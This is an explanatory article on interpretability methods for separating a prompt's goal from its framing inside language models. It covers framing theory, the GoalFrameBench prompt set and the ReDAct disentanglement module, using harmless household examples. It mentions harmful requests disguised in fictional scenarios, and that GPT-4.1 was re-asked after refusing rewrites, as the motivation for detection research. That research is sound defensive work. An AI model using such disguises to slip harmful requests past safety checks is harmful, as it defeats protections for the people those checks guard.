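# Separating a prompt's goal from its framing inside large language models, layer by layer

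## What goal, framing and layers mean

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt. Two prompts can ask for the same thing in very different ways. Interpretability researchers, who study how these models work internally, want to know whether a model's internal state represents what someone asks for separately from how they ask for it. This matters partly for safety, because people sometimes hide a harmful request inside an innocent-looking scenario. The basic ideas also apply to harmless requests, and six household prompts are enough to explain them.

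| | Remove a wine stain | Silence a squeaky hinge |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain request** | How do I get red wine out of a cotton tablecloth? | How do I stop a door hinge squeaking? |
| **Film scene** | Write a film scene in which a butler shows a new maid how to get red wine out of a cotton tablecloth. | Write a film scene in which a butler shows a new maid how to stop a door hinge squeaking. |
| **Anxious guest** | I'm staying with my partner's parents and I feel terrible. I've spilled red wine on their cotton tablecloth. Please, how do I get it out? | I'm staying with my partner's parents and I feel terrible. Their door hinge squeaks whenever I get up at night. Please, how do I stop it? |

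The prompts in each column share a goal, which is the task or information they ask for, however they are worded. The prompts in each row share a framing, which is the scenario, role, stated purpose, tone or emphasis that surrounds the request. Two prompts from the same column make a goal pair, with the same goal but different framings, and two from the same row make a framing pair, with the same framing but different goals.

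Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, write this as $X = \mathcal{S}(G, F)$, where $X$ is the prompt, $G$ the goal, $F$ the framing, and $\mathcal{S}$ whatever process turns the goal and framing into words. They call the plain row a "null framing". For simplicity, they also assume that $G$ and $F$ together account for everything in the prompt. Anything that isn't part of the goal therefore counts as framing, including the length of the guest's plea, which is three times that of the question.

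### Where the idea of framing comes from

The term "framing" began in psychology with a narrower meaning. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people, and 72% preferred a programme certain to save 200 lives over one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Another 155 people saw the same two programmes described by the number of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option, now worded as 400 people dying.

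A more familiar example contrasts "90% survival" with "10% mortality". Farzam and colleagues credit it to the 1981 article, but the figures come from a 1982 study of lung cancer treatments by McNeil and colleagues, which Tversky and Kahneman describe in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). Among respondents who read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read that 10 of 100 die.

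Tversky and Kahneman point out that such reversals would vanish if people recoded every version of a problem into one standard form before choosing. Listeners do something like this when they forget whether a sentence was active or passive but remember its content. People don't do it reliably with choices. A goal representation inside a language model would be such a standard form, a single internal code for "remove the wine stain" that is the same in all three rows of the table.

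Communication researchers later extended the term "framing" to include emphasis frames, which highlight some considerations over others. Asghari and Nenno (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, give the example of a political trial that the defendant calls a witch hunt and the prosecutor calls a matter of the rule of law. Farzam and colleagues draw on Chong and Druckman's 2007 review of framing theory for the general idea that the same proposition can be presented in different ways. On their reading, an emphasis frame changes how much weight an audience gives each consideration without changing the proposition.

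They turn this into a formula for when a model complies with a request and when it refuses:

$$\Pi(X) = \omega(F)^\top (r_T - b_T), \qquad \text{comply if } \Pi(X) > U.$$

Here $T$ is the task that the goal picks out, $r_T$ and $b_T$ list its rewards and penalties on several considerations, $\omega(F)$ is the set of weights that the framing supplies, and $U$ is a threshold. As an invented example, suppose stain advice is worth +2 on usefulness and −1 on safety, since some cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A plain request weights both at 1, which gives a score of 1. A framing that emphasizes the toddler under the table might weight usefulness at 0.5 and safety at 2, which gives −1. With the threshold at zero, the model answers the first prompt and refuses the second, although the task's rewards and penalties are the same. Farzam and colleagues posit the weights $\omega(F)$ but do not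 measure them. The formula also assumes that framing changes only $\omega$, never $T$, and this is the contentious assumption.

Research on language models uses "framing" in all of these senses. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) uses the narrow one. In that study, a logically equivalent rewording raised the share of responses choosing one of two options from 4.3% to 68.8%. *FramingQA* (2026) varies the assumption built into a question while keeping the evidence fixed. Asghari and Nenno use the term in a deeper sense, for worldviews such as the "strict father" model of authority.

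Farzam and colleagues use "prompt framing" to mean something broader than either equivalence or emphasis. The film scene adds a butler, a maid and a different kind of text to write, so it neither restates the plain question in equivalent terms nor just stresses one side of it. The guest's plea adds facts about the speaker and a lot of emotion. So a result about survival rates doesn't necessarily apply to film scenes.

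### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers, and each of its vectors has 4,096 numbers.

Each layer does two things. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, in proportions that the model computes from the vectors themselves. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both operations add their result to the existing vector and do not replace it:

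$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}.$$

Each layer adds an attention result $a$ and a feed-forward result $m$ to each token's vector, and $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $\ell$. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer is an activation, or hidden state. What an early layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels or outweighs it, so it makes sense to ask at what depth a property of the prompt appears and how long it lasts. To compare models with different numbers of layers, we use relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 24 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.75.

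The choice of token matters because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The activation at "Write", the first word of the film prompt, therefore cannot contain any information about wine. The activation at the last token can draw on the whole prompt, so Asghari and Nenno expected information about a frame to reach that token at around the middle layers.

To find out what an activation contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. They might collect activations from many stain prompts and many hinge prompts, label them, and fit a score $w \cdot h + b$ that is positive for one goal and negative for the other. The vector $w$ gives a direction in activation space along which the goal varies. A cruder way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation of the plain prompts from that of the film prompts. A probe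 that works shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether a direction affects the output by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs.

### Four meanings of "separate"

When a researcher reports that a model separates goal from framing, the claim could be any of these:

1. **Readable.** One probe can recover the goal from the activation, and another can recover the framing.
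2. **Exclusive.** There is a goal representation that carries the goal and not the framing, and a framing representation that carries the framing and not the goal.
3. **Perpendicular.** The goal and the framing lie along directions at right angles, so that the inner product of the two is zero.
4. **Independently changeable.** Altering the framing part changes how the output presents things and leaves its substance alone, and the reverse holds for the goal part.

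These are easy to confuse, and a toy model shows why they should be kept separate. Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Let $g$ be +1 for the stain and −1 for the hinge, and $f$ be +1 for the film scene and −1 for the plain request. Here are two ways a model might store $g$ and $f$.

| Prompt | Layout A: $(g+f,\; g-f)$ | Layout B: $(g+f,\; f)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stain, film scene | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
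| Stain, plain | (0, 2) | (0, −1) |
| Hinge, film scene | (0, −2) | (0, 1) |
| Hinge, plain | (−2, 0) | (−2, −1) |

In layout A, suppose a researcher names the first number the goal representation and the second the framing representation. The two axes are perfectly perpendicular, and both factors are readable, since half the sum of the numbers gives $g$ and half their difference gives $f$. But neither representation is exclusive. The first number is 2 for the stain in a film scene and 0 for the same stain in a plain request. Nor can anyone change the factors independently along these axes: adding 1 to the first number shifts $g$ and $f$ by a half each. (Turning the axes by 45 degrees would cure all of this, but a zero inner product gives no hint that the axes need turning.)

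In layout B, by contrast, goal and framing can be separated even though their directions are not perpendicular. Changing the goal moves the activation along (1, 0), and changing the framing moves it along (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away. The second number depends only on the framing, and the first minus the second depends only on the goal. Adding (1, 1) to the activation therefore changes the framing without changing the goal, provided that later layers use those same two quantities. So perpendicular directions are neither necessary nor sufficient for the kinds of separation that matter most for detecting or controlling framing.

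Real models show a similar gap between reading a concept and changing it. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, and fed them to two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a longer list of features, most of them zero. The features looked well separated by the usual correlational measures, and most were sensitive to only one concept. The researchers then steered with the best feature for each concept and divided the change in that concept by the summed changes in the others. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three kinds of autoencoder, so the side effects typically added up to more than the intended effect.

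Mueller and colleagues also found that steering with two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 or higher. The features did not interact, yet each disturbed several concepts. Non-interaction describes effects on the output rather than angles between vectors, so it differs from being perpendicular, but either can mislead people into thinking that a feature affects only one concept. The ratios show that such side effects can occur, but not how often steering for goal or framing would cause them, because the test sentences came from an artificial grammar and covered only four concepts.

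For the household prompts, the demanding version of the test would take the plain stain question and push its activation along the film direction. The test would succeed if the model wrote a film scene about getting wine out of a tablecloth. If the scene were about oiling a hinge instead, the push would have changed the goal as well as the framing, which would mean that the two can be read from the activation but not changed independently.

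### When the framing changes the task

The film row arguably replaces the goal with a different one, writing a scene, instead of reframing it. This difficulty is more basic, and no measurement of activations can settle it. A good answer to the plain question says what to apply, in what order and for how long, while a good scene about stain removal has dialogue and some tension, and might cut away before the cloth is dry. If the goal has changed, the framing has affected $T$ in the formula above and altered the payoffs as well as the weights.

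Framing theorists Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) argue in *The End of Framing as we Know it* that equivalence framing varies the presentation of the same information, whereas emphasis framing varies the content. If the content differs, an apparent framing effect may just be the effect of a more persuasive message. They want researchers to specify which kind of framing they mean instead of using "framing" alone. Their view contradicts the reading that emphasis leaves the proposition intact. Prompt framing is more open to their objection because it is looser than emphasis framing.

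Results on harmless tasks give some idea of how much framing affects a model's answers. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) use the term "construal selection" for prompts that make one input look like a different kind of problem. They took questions that require combining several facts and presented each as a direct question, a search for supporting facts, a chain of reasoning and a comparison. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of their three models, had an answer score of about 0.72 under the first three presentations and 0.67 under the comparison. Mistral-7B's score barely changed. Prompts that changed the criterion of judgement had a larger effect. When the criterion varied, for example between looking for contradiction and looking for support, Qwen3-4B changed its label at least once on 24% of sentence pairs, and the weakest model did so on 57%.

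That is mildly reassuring about construal, but less than it seems, because Kim and colleagues made every response follow a fixed data format. This prevented the change in format that a film scene brings.

The best defence of the split is to define the goal by the information sought, not by the form of the text that delivers it. The stain question and the film scene then share a goal if someone who read the scene could go and clean the tablecloth. Under this definition, "same goal" has to be checked for each pair of prompts. A single phrase can change the result. The film prompts in the table have the butler *show the maid how*; if he merely "deals with" the stain, he could throw the cloth away. Farzam and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to generate the variations in their set of prompts. One of its benign film prompts, about protecting creative work from piracy, would pass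 this check because it asks for the precise steps that the character takes.

The defender can also accept a partial split. Farzam and colleagues, whose ReDAct module produces the two representations, do not aim for zero overlap between them. They infer that the representations can never be fully perpendicular because many pairings of goal and framing make no sense. Many pairings do make no sense, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model could store the goal on one axis and the framing on another even if some combinations never occur. The missing combinations do make goal and framing correlated. If pleas nearly always concern household accidents, for example, you can partly predict the goal from the framing, whatever the angle between the vectors.

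Some framings change the task more than others. In the plea, the guest still asks for instructions, although the plea also invites some reassurance. The film scene changes the genre of the answer, so a probe that distinguishes film prompts from plain ones may be detecting the model's preparation to write a script. Calling both "framing" obscures this difference. A split between the plain question and the plea is much harder to attribute to a change of task than one that appears only with the film scene.

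## Building prompts in which goal and framing vary separately

Ordinary prompts can't show whether a model separates goal from framing, because the two are correlated. Suppose nearly every real prompt about a wine stain comes from an anxious guest, and nearly every one about a squeaky hinge is a plain question. A probe trained on these prompts to recognize the ones about stains could do very well by detecting distress.

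A probe can identify a prompt's goal with perfect accuracy even if its score also depends on framing. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows this with two scores, adapted here to household prompts about a stain or a hinge. Let $T$ be 1 for the stain and 0 for the hinge, and let $N$ be 1 for a plea and 0 for a plain question. One probe computes $s_1 = T$ and another computes $s_2 = T + \alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the second probe gives stain prompts a score of 1 or 1.5 and hinge prompts a score of 0 or 0.5. Both probes rank every stain prompt above every hinge prompt, but only the second probe's score changes when a plea is reworded as a plain question.

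Klein measured this effect on product reviews. Before any selection, reviewers referred to themselves in 66% of negative reviews and 68% of positive ones. Klein selected training reviews so that 90% of the negative ones used the first person and 90% of the positive ones did not, then trained probes to read sentiment from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes learned the link that this selection had created between the first person and negative sentiment. Adding or removing a first-person reference, for example by changing "Would recommend" to "I would recommend", shifted the typical probe's sentiment score by 12–17% of the gap between negative and positive reviews. When probes were trained on a balanced selection, the scores of the most accurate ones shifted by no more than 8% on average in either direction.

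Balanced training data did not always keep probes from responding to the wrong attribute. Klein also trained probes for the quality of a restaurant's service on reviews in which service and food were unrelated. When an edit changed only the opinion of the food, the outputs of the best probes on Qwen still moved by 2–28% of the gap. Klein attributes this partly to the similarity between the service and food directions inside the model.

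Mueller and colleagues varied the correlation between two concepts in artificial sentences and found that probes recovered the concepts equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 but did worse above it. Klein's 90% selection amounts to a correlation of 0.8, so the two results are compatible. At a correlation of 1, every prompt about a stain contains a plea and vice versa. Both labels then pick out the same prompts, so no method can separate them without further assumptions. Mueller and colleagues add that a couple of exceptions are enough in theory, so researchers write the exceptions themselves.

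### A grid of goals and framings

The model $X = \mathcal{S}(G, F)$ suggests how to do this: choose a goal and a framing separately, then write the prompt that combines them. Farzam and colleagues define two sets of pairs over the resulting prompts:

$$\mathcal{P}_G = \{(i,j) : G_i = G_j,\; F_i \neq F_j,\; i<j\}$$

$$\mathcal{P}_F = \{(i,j) : F_i = F_j,\; G_i \neq G_j,\; i<j\}$$

The first set holds the goal pairs and the second the framing pairs. The condition $i<j$ just makes sure that each pair counts once.

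Adding a third household goal, reviving a drooping basil plant, to the stain and the hinge gives a grid of nine prompts:

| | Wine stain | Squeaky hinge | Drooping basil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain request** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Film scene** | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Anxious guest** | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Each column contains three goal pairs, such as 1–4, 1–7 and 4–7 in the stain column, for nine in total. Each row contains three framing pairs, such as 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 in the plain row, also for nine in total. The other 18 of the 36 possible pairs, such as 1–5, differ in both goal and framing, so they belong to neither set. A full grid with $a$ goals and $b$ framings has $ab(b-1)/2$ goal pairs and $ab(a-1)/2$ framing pairs.

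In this grid, knowing a prompt's framing doesn't help in guessing its goal. With only prompts 1, 5 and 9, each goal would have its own framing, so there would be no pairs to learn from. Adding prompt 2 creates one framing pair (with prompt 1) and one goal pair (with prompt 5). ReDAct learns from such pairs through a contrastive loss, which pulls together the two goal representations in each goal pair and the two framing representations in each framing pair.

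### GoalFrameBench

Farzam and colleagues built a much larger set of this kind, GoalFrameBench. Its harmful starting prompts, or seeds, are requests that an earlier project had disguised in scenarios, and its harmless seeds come from a collection of benchmarks for testing safety training. They then asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite each seed in two ways, one that kept the scenario, style and tone but pursued a different goal, and one that kept the goal but invented a new scenario.

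With a harmless seed such as the butler's film scene, the first instruction might produce the same butler showing the same maid how to oil a hinge. The second might produce a grandmother's letter about red wine stains on cotton. Farzam and colleagues asked for up to ten variants of each kind per seed, and allowed three attempts when GPT-4.1 refused. They made harmless prompts by replacing the goal of a harmful prompt with a harmless one. This control is useful because film scripts and novels then appear with both harmful and harmless goals, so a fictional setting alone doesn't mark a prompt as harmful.

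The resulting dataset has four quadrants: a harmful goal in varied framings, a harmless goal in varied framings, the framing of a harmful prompt with varied goals, and the framing of a harmless prompt with varied goals. Together they contain 5,286 prompts, including the seeds. Farzam and colleagues then added 983 bare goals as examples of "null framing", for a total of 6,269. From these they drew 86,824 goal pairs and 89,419 framing pairs, which is less than 1% of all possible pairs. Before training, they cut every quadrant to the size of the smallest.

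The pairs do not cover the grid evenly. If all 983 bare goals shared a single null framing, they alone would form more than 480,000 framing pairs, over five times the reported total. The list must therefore leave out most of those pairs or treat the bare goals as having different framings. If each bare goal is distinct, there are on average 6.4 prompts per goal, and an even spread would give only about 17,000 goal pairs. The reported number is five times higher, so a minority of goals probably supplies most of the pairs.

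Outsiders can't check this, because Farzam and colleagues did not release the corpus with their preprint. They published the rewriting instructions and a few examples from each quadrant.

### What the pairs preserve

Farzam and colleagues support the construction with a theorem, Proposition 4.1. It assumes that there are finitely many goals and framings, and that every goal appears in at least one goal pair and every framing in at least one framing pair. The pairs are then a sufficient statistic for how often each goal and each framing occurs, meaning that the list of pairs keeps all the information about those frequencies.

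In the proof, each prompt is a dot, and a line joins any two prompts that form a goal pair. Prompts with the same goal form one connected cluster, and no line joins prompts with different goals, so the size of each cluster is the number of prompts with that goal. The nine household prompts form three clusters of three. Because the clusters are unlabeled, you can tell that three goals occur three times each, but not which cluster is about basil. Lines between framing pairs give the framing counts in the same way.

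Farzam and colleagues present the proposition as a justification for why the two factors can be learned from the pairs, but it proves less than that. The proposition does not involve activations, so it would hold even for a model that stored goal and framing inseparably, or with no model at all.

The proposition doesn't even require goal and framing to be unrelated in the data. Take nine prompts again, but distribute them like this:

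| | Wine stain | Squeaky hinge | Drooping basil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain request** | 2 prompts | none | 1 prompt |
| **Film scene** | 1 prompt | 2 prompts | none |
| **Anxious guest** | none | 1 prompt | 2 prompts |

Every goal and every framing still occurs three times, and the conditions of the proposition still hold. But someone who knows the framing can now guess the goal correctly two times in three, up from one in three with the full grid. A probe trained on these prompts could make the error that Klein describes.

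The proposition also needs every goal and framing to be present, and Farzam and colleagues give a lemma for how many prompts this takes when a researcher draws them at random. If $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest goal or framing, the required number is

$$n \geq \frac{1}{p_{\min}} \max\!\left(\log\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{\delta},\; \log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{G}|$ and $|\mathcal{F}|$ are the numbers of goals and framings. Every value then appears at least once with probability $1-2\delta$ or more. With 100 goals, 100 framings, a rarest probability of 0.01 and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $100 \times \log 2000$, or about 760 prompts, for a 90% guarantee. The reasoning is that 760 draws miss a value of probability 0.01 about one time in 2,000. With 100 goals, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%, and the same goes for the framings.

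The figure of 760 prompts is a best case, because 100 values can all have a probability of at least 0.01 only if they are equally common. If the rarest had a probability of 0.001, the number would rise to about 7,600. Appearing once is also not enough for the proposition, since a framing that occurs in a single prompt can't be part of a framing pair. 760 prompts can fill at most 7.6% of the 10,000 combinations of 100 goals and 100 framings. The lemma matters less for GoalFrameBench, where Farzam and colleagues say they secured coverage by design, giving each framing several goals and each goal several framings.

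### How rewriting can spoil the pairs

A pair's labels are correct only if the rewrites preserve what they were supposed to. If the butler in GPT-4.1's version just throws the tablecloth away, the pair is still labeled "same goal" even though the goal has changed. Farzam and colleagues describe retrying after refusals and cleaning up the output, but they don't describe checking the rewrites for this kind of error.

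Asking another model to do the checking may not be enough. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made one small change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent". Four language models judged whether the altered passage still meant the same as the original, first with only that change and then after Gemma 4 31B, one of the four, had reworded everything around the altered sentence. The rewording raised wrongful approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge. DeepSeek V4 Flash approved 12 of 73 passages before the rewording and 60 of 77 after. A short checklist of things to compare, such as certainty, frequency and scope, reduced DeepSeek's wrongful approvals to 1 of 78, although the most lenient judge still approved 19 of 80.

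Kaliutau's rewriter was instructed to preserve every other claim, but a review of 24 rewrites found a possible further shift in meaning in 20. GPT-4.1 had much more freedom because it was asked to invent new scenarios. However, a goal such as stain removal can stay the same through changes that would distort a scientific claim. The checklist looks worth using on prompt pairs, but Kaliutau did not test how often it rejects good paraphrases.

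The framing can also shift between prompts that are meant to share it. In one published framing pair, both prompts describe a novelist writing a chapter and give realism as the purpose. But the prompt about getting home safely after drinks is for a workplace drama, while the one about how cults recruit members is for a psychological thriller. GPT-4.1 kept the novelist but changed the genre and mood to suit the subject. The two prompts share a framing only if the definition of framing is broad enough to allow those changes.

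Some goals and framings are hard to combine. A eulogy can explain how to stop a hinge from squeaking, but a model asked to write one will probably turn it into comedy or mention the hinge only in passing. In a grid of goals and framings, the cells for such awkward combinations either stay empty or contain the worst examples in their row and column. Refusals have a similar effect, since GPT-4.1 is likely to refuse the most openly harmful combinations most often.

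Rewriting outward from seeds also leaves many other cells empty. One seed with ten new framings and ten new goals yields 21 prompts, which fill one row and one column of a grid of 11 goals and 11 framings that has 121 cells. Each new goal occurs in only one framing until the bare goal is added, which gives it a goal pair. The new framings still need further rewrites to form framing pairs, because the bare goals don't use them.

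GPT-4.1's writing style can also affect the comparison. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a response. Its accuracy was 97.1%, compared with 20% for guessing, and stayed above 90% even after another model had rephrased or translated the texts. A shared style isn't a problem when GPT-4.1 wrote both prompts in a comparison. But the bare goals in GoalFrameBench come from the benchmarks, so a probe that separates "null framing" from the rest may only be detecting GPT-4.1's style. Having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the bare goals too would remove most of this difference.

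Finally, certain words reveal a prompt's goal or framing. "Script" and "character" identify a film prompt, and "wine" and "tablecloth" identify the stain in every framing. GPT-4.1 adds to these cues when it copies phrases from the seed into each variant, which its instruction to keep style and structure encourages. Pairing prompts doesn't remove the cues, so researchers also need a lexical baseline, a classifier that uses only the words. The two instructions also differ in how openly the rewrite should state its goal, so directness may vary along with the factor that GPT-4.1 was supposed to change.

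### Other ways to build the set

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving up free rewriting. Here is how the main designs would treat the household prompts:

| Design | Household version | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Free rewrites from seeds | GPT-4.1 invents new scenarios for the stain and new goals for the butler | The intended goal or framing of each pair |
| Full 2 by 2 | Equal numbers of stain pleas, plain stain questions, hinge pleas and plain hinge questions | Any overall correlation between the two factors |
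| Matched groups | Every household problem appears once in each of six framings | Differences in subject between framings |
| Fixed prefixes | "This is urgent." goes in front of an unchanged question | The exact wording of the request |

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) uses a full 2 by 2 design for moral questions. The first factor is whether the question appeals to a rule or to consequences, and the second is whether the correct verdict permits or prohibits the action. The second factor is a property of the answer, so it isn't quite a goal in the sense used here. The training set has 180 examples in each of the four cells, so the style of a question doesn't predict the verdict.

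The balance holds for the set as a whole but not within each of the benchmarks from which Shi drew the scenarios, so a scenario's source partly predicts the style of its question. A probe could therefore identify the style by recognizing the source. Shi describes every scenario as having both a rule question and a consequence question, but the source could not predict the style if the set included both versions of every scenario. Shi's question templates are also so regular that classifiers using only words separated the styles perfectly on test questions built from the same templates.

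Matched groups address the problem of sources. In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) wrote 653 everyday emotional concerns in six versions each, one base version and five framed by documentation, understanding, an institution, liability and a supportive role. The resulting 3,918 prompts give 9,795 goal pairs (same concern, different framing) and about 1.3 million framing pairs (same framing, different concern). Because every concern appears in every framing, no framing has an easier or sadder set of concerns than another.

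The design also allows cleaner tests. Bedoui and colleagues kept all six versions of a concern on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that a probe could not score well just because it had been trained on another version of the same concern. In a separate test, they trained on five framings and tested on the sixth. On the household grid, one could train a framing probe on the stain and hinge prompts and test it on the basil prompts, or train a goal probe on the plain questions and film scenes and test it on the pleas.

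However, some of their framings also change the content. In one example, the base version describes feeling unsettled and unsure what to make of it. The institutional version only adds a phrase about a support setting before this sentence. The liability version adds a worry about relationships and daily functioning, which is new information about the person. The documentation version turns the message into a note about a patient. If a model responds differently to the liability version, the cause may be the added worry rather than the framing.

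Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, object to paraphrasing because, when framing and task share the same words, a change in a model's behaviour could come from the framing, an altered task or a more specific request. They instead leave the task unchanged and put a short prefix before it, such as a claim of urgency or an appeal to past cooperation. Their set has 400 prefixes of 3 to 19 words, covering 13 strategies with about 30 wordings each, and every prefix can go with any task. Using many wordings per strategy makes it harder to mistake the effect of one phrase for the effect of the strategy. They also use nonsense prefixes as a baseline, since any text placed before a request might change the response.

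Prefixes give the tightest control over the goal, but not complete control. One of the examples asks how the model would approach the task "in a theoretical framework", which arguably requests a discussion of the task instead of its completion. Prefixes also limit which framings a researcher can study. The guest's distress fits into a prefix, but the film scene with the butler and the maid does not, because the request has to be part of the scene's plot. Disguised requests often work like the film scene, so researchers who study them have to accept rewrites and check that each one keeps the original goal.

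## Training a module to split an activation into goal and framing

Farzam and colleagues use their prompt pairs to train ReDAct ("Representation Disentanglement on Activations"), a small network that takes one activation from a language model and returns two vectors, a goal representation $v_g$ and a framing representation $v_f$. The language model's weights are frozen during training, so ReDAct can only rearrange information the activation already contains, though it may bring out distinctions the language model never uses.

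### From one activation to two vectors

Suppose Llama-3-8B is processing the film prompt about the wine stain. ReDAct takes the activations after one layer, say layer 24, one token at a time. The activation at "tablecloth" is a vector of 4,096 numbers. A network called the goal head turns it into a shorter vector, $v_g$, and a second network, the framing head, turns it into another, $v_f$. Both heads have two layers, with 512 hidden units, but they have separate weights. A decoder with 1,024 hidden units then joins $v_g$ and $v_f$ end to end and is trained to rebuild the original activation from them.

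Farzam and colleagues don't give the length of $v_g$ and $v_f$. They found the length made little difference to the separation but affected the detection of disguised requests. If each vector has a few hundred numbers, the module has about nine million weights, roughly a thousandth of the language model's eight billion.

They also tried combining the activations of all tokens into one vector first, but preferred to keep the tokens separate because that was easier to interpret and more useful for later tasks. Their pairs link whole prompts, and two prompts with the same goal usually differ in length, so they leave open which token in one should match which token in the other. At some tokens, separating the goal from the framing is impossible. For example, the activation at "Write" is the same in the film prompts about the stain and the hinge, so no goal head could distinguish the two prompts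 there.

Each layer of the language model needs its own ReDAct module. Farzam and colleagues trained each module for three epochs, or passes through the training pairs. For Llama-3-8B, an epoch took about 75 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, so training took roughly 4 hours per layer and 128 GPU-hours for all 32 layers. An academic group can afford this, but another language model would need its own set of modules.

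### The loss terms

Training adjusts the heads and the decoder to reduce a total loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{G} + \mathcal{L}^{F} + \lambda_{\text{orth}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} + \lambda_{\text{recon}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}},$$

with $\lambda_{\text{orth}} = 0.5$ and $\lambda_{\text{recon}} = 1$. The first two terms are contrastive losses of a standard type called InfoNCE. For the goal head, with $K$ goal pairs in a batch, the loss is

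$$\mathcal{L}^{G} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{\langle v_g^{(i)},\,v_g^{(i+)}\rangle/\tau}}{e^{\langle v_g^{(i)},\,v_g^{(i+)}\rangle/\tau}+\sum_{j} m_{ij}\,e^{\langle v_g^{(i)},\,v_g^{(j)}\rangle/\tau}}.$$

The goal head is trained to make each prompt $i$, the anchor, more similar to its partner $i+$, which has the same goal, than to the other prompts in the batch. Similarity is measured by the inner product. The mask $m_{ij}$ is 0 when prompts $i$ and $j$ share a goal and 1 otherwise. Without it, a second stain prompt in the batch would be treated as having a different goal, and training would push it away from the first.

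The temperature $\tau$ sets how large a lead the partner needs. Let the anchor be the stain film scene and its partner the stain plea, with a similarity of 0.8. The wrong candidates are the hinge film scene, at 0.5, and the plain question about basil, at 0.3. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{(0.5-0.8)/0.1} + e^{(0.3-0.8)/0.1}\right) = \log\left(1 + e^{-3} + e^{-5}\right) \approx 0.055.$$

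At a temperature of 1, the same similarities give $\log(1 + e^{-0.3} + e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.85$. ReDAct uses 0.1, so a lead of a few tenths in similarity brings the loss close to zero. Most of the remaining gradient on the wrong candidates falls on the closest one. The hinge film scene receives 88% of it, compared with 55% at a temperature of 1.

The hinge film scene is also the most instructive wrong candidate, because it has the same framing as the anchor. If $v_g$ still contained much of the "film scene" framing, this candidate would score highly and the loss would rise. Such candidates must be rare, though. Going by the number of framing pairs in GoalFrameBench, an average prompt shares its framing with about 29 others. ReDAct trains on eight pairs at a time, which leaves at most seven wrong candidates. If these were random prompts, one would share the anchor's framing only about 3% of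 the time. Farzam and colleagues add up the gradients from eight batches before each update, but this doesn't add candidates to any one comparison. The main pressure to drop the framing from $v_g$ therefore comes from pulling partners together, since the partners have different framings.

The framing loss $\mathcal{L}^{F}$ works the same way on framing pairs. The orthogonality loss is the average squared inner product $\langle v_g, v_f\rangle^2$ between each activation's goal and framing representations, and is zero when they are perpendicular. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the activation and the decoder's copy of it. It is meant to stop the heads from discarding information.

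Reconstruction forces $v_g$ and $v_f$ to carry information that belongs to neither goal nor framing. An activation at "tablecloth" encodes which word the model has just read, where it stands in the sentence and much else. The decoder needs these details to rebuild the activation, and it can get them only from $v_g$ and $v_f$. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that goal and framing account for everything in a prompt, but the network's activations still contain the other details.

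This combination of losses has precedents. *Domain Separation Networks* (2016) trained one encoder to capture what two datasets share and others to capture what is private to each, using a reconstruction loss, a similarity loss and a soft orthogonality constraint. ReDAct's main addition is to use its pairs to assign a factor to each head.

It is unclear whether ReDAct includes gradient reversal. Farzam and colleagues say in their main text that they add it to reduce leakage further, but in the appendix they say only that they "experimented with" an adversarial classifier. Such a classifier might learn to predict the goal from $v_f$. During training, a gradient reversal layer passes $v_f$ to the classifier unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient sent back to the framing head. The classifier therefore learns to predict the goal better, while the framing head learns to make the goal harder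 to predict.

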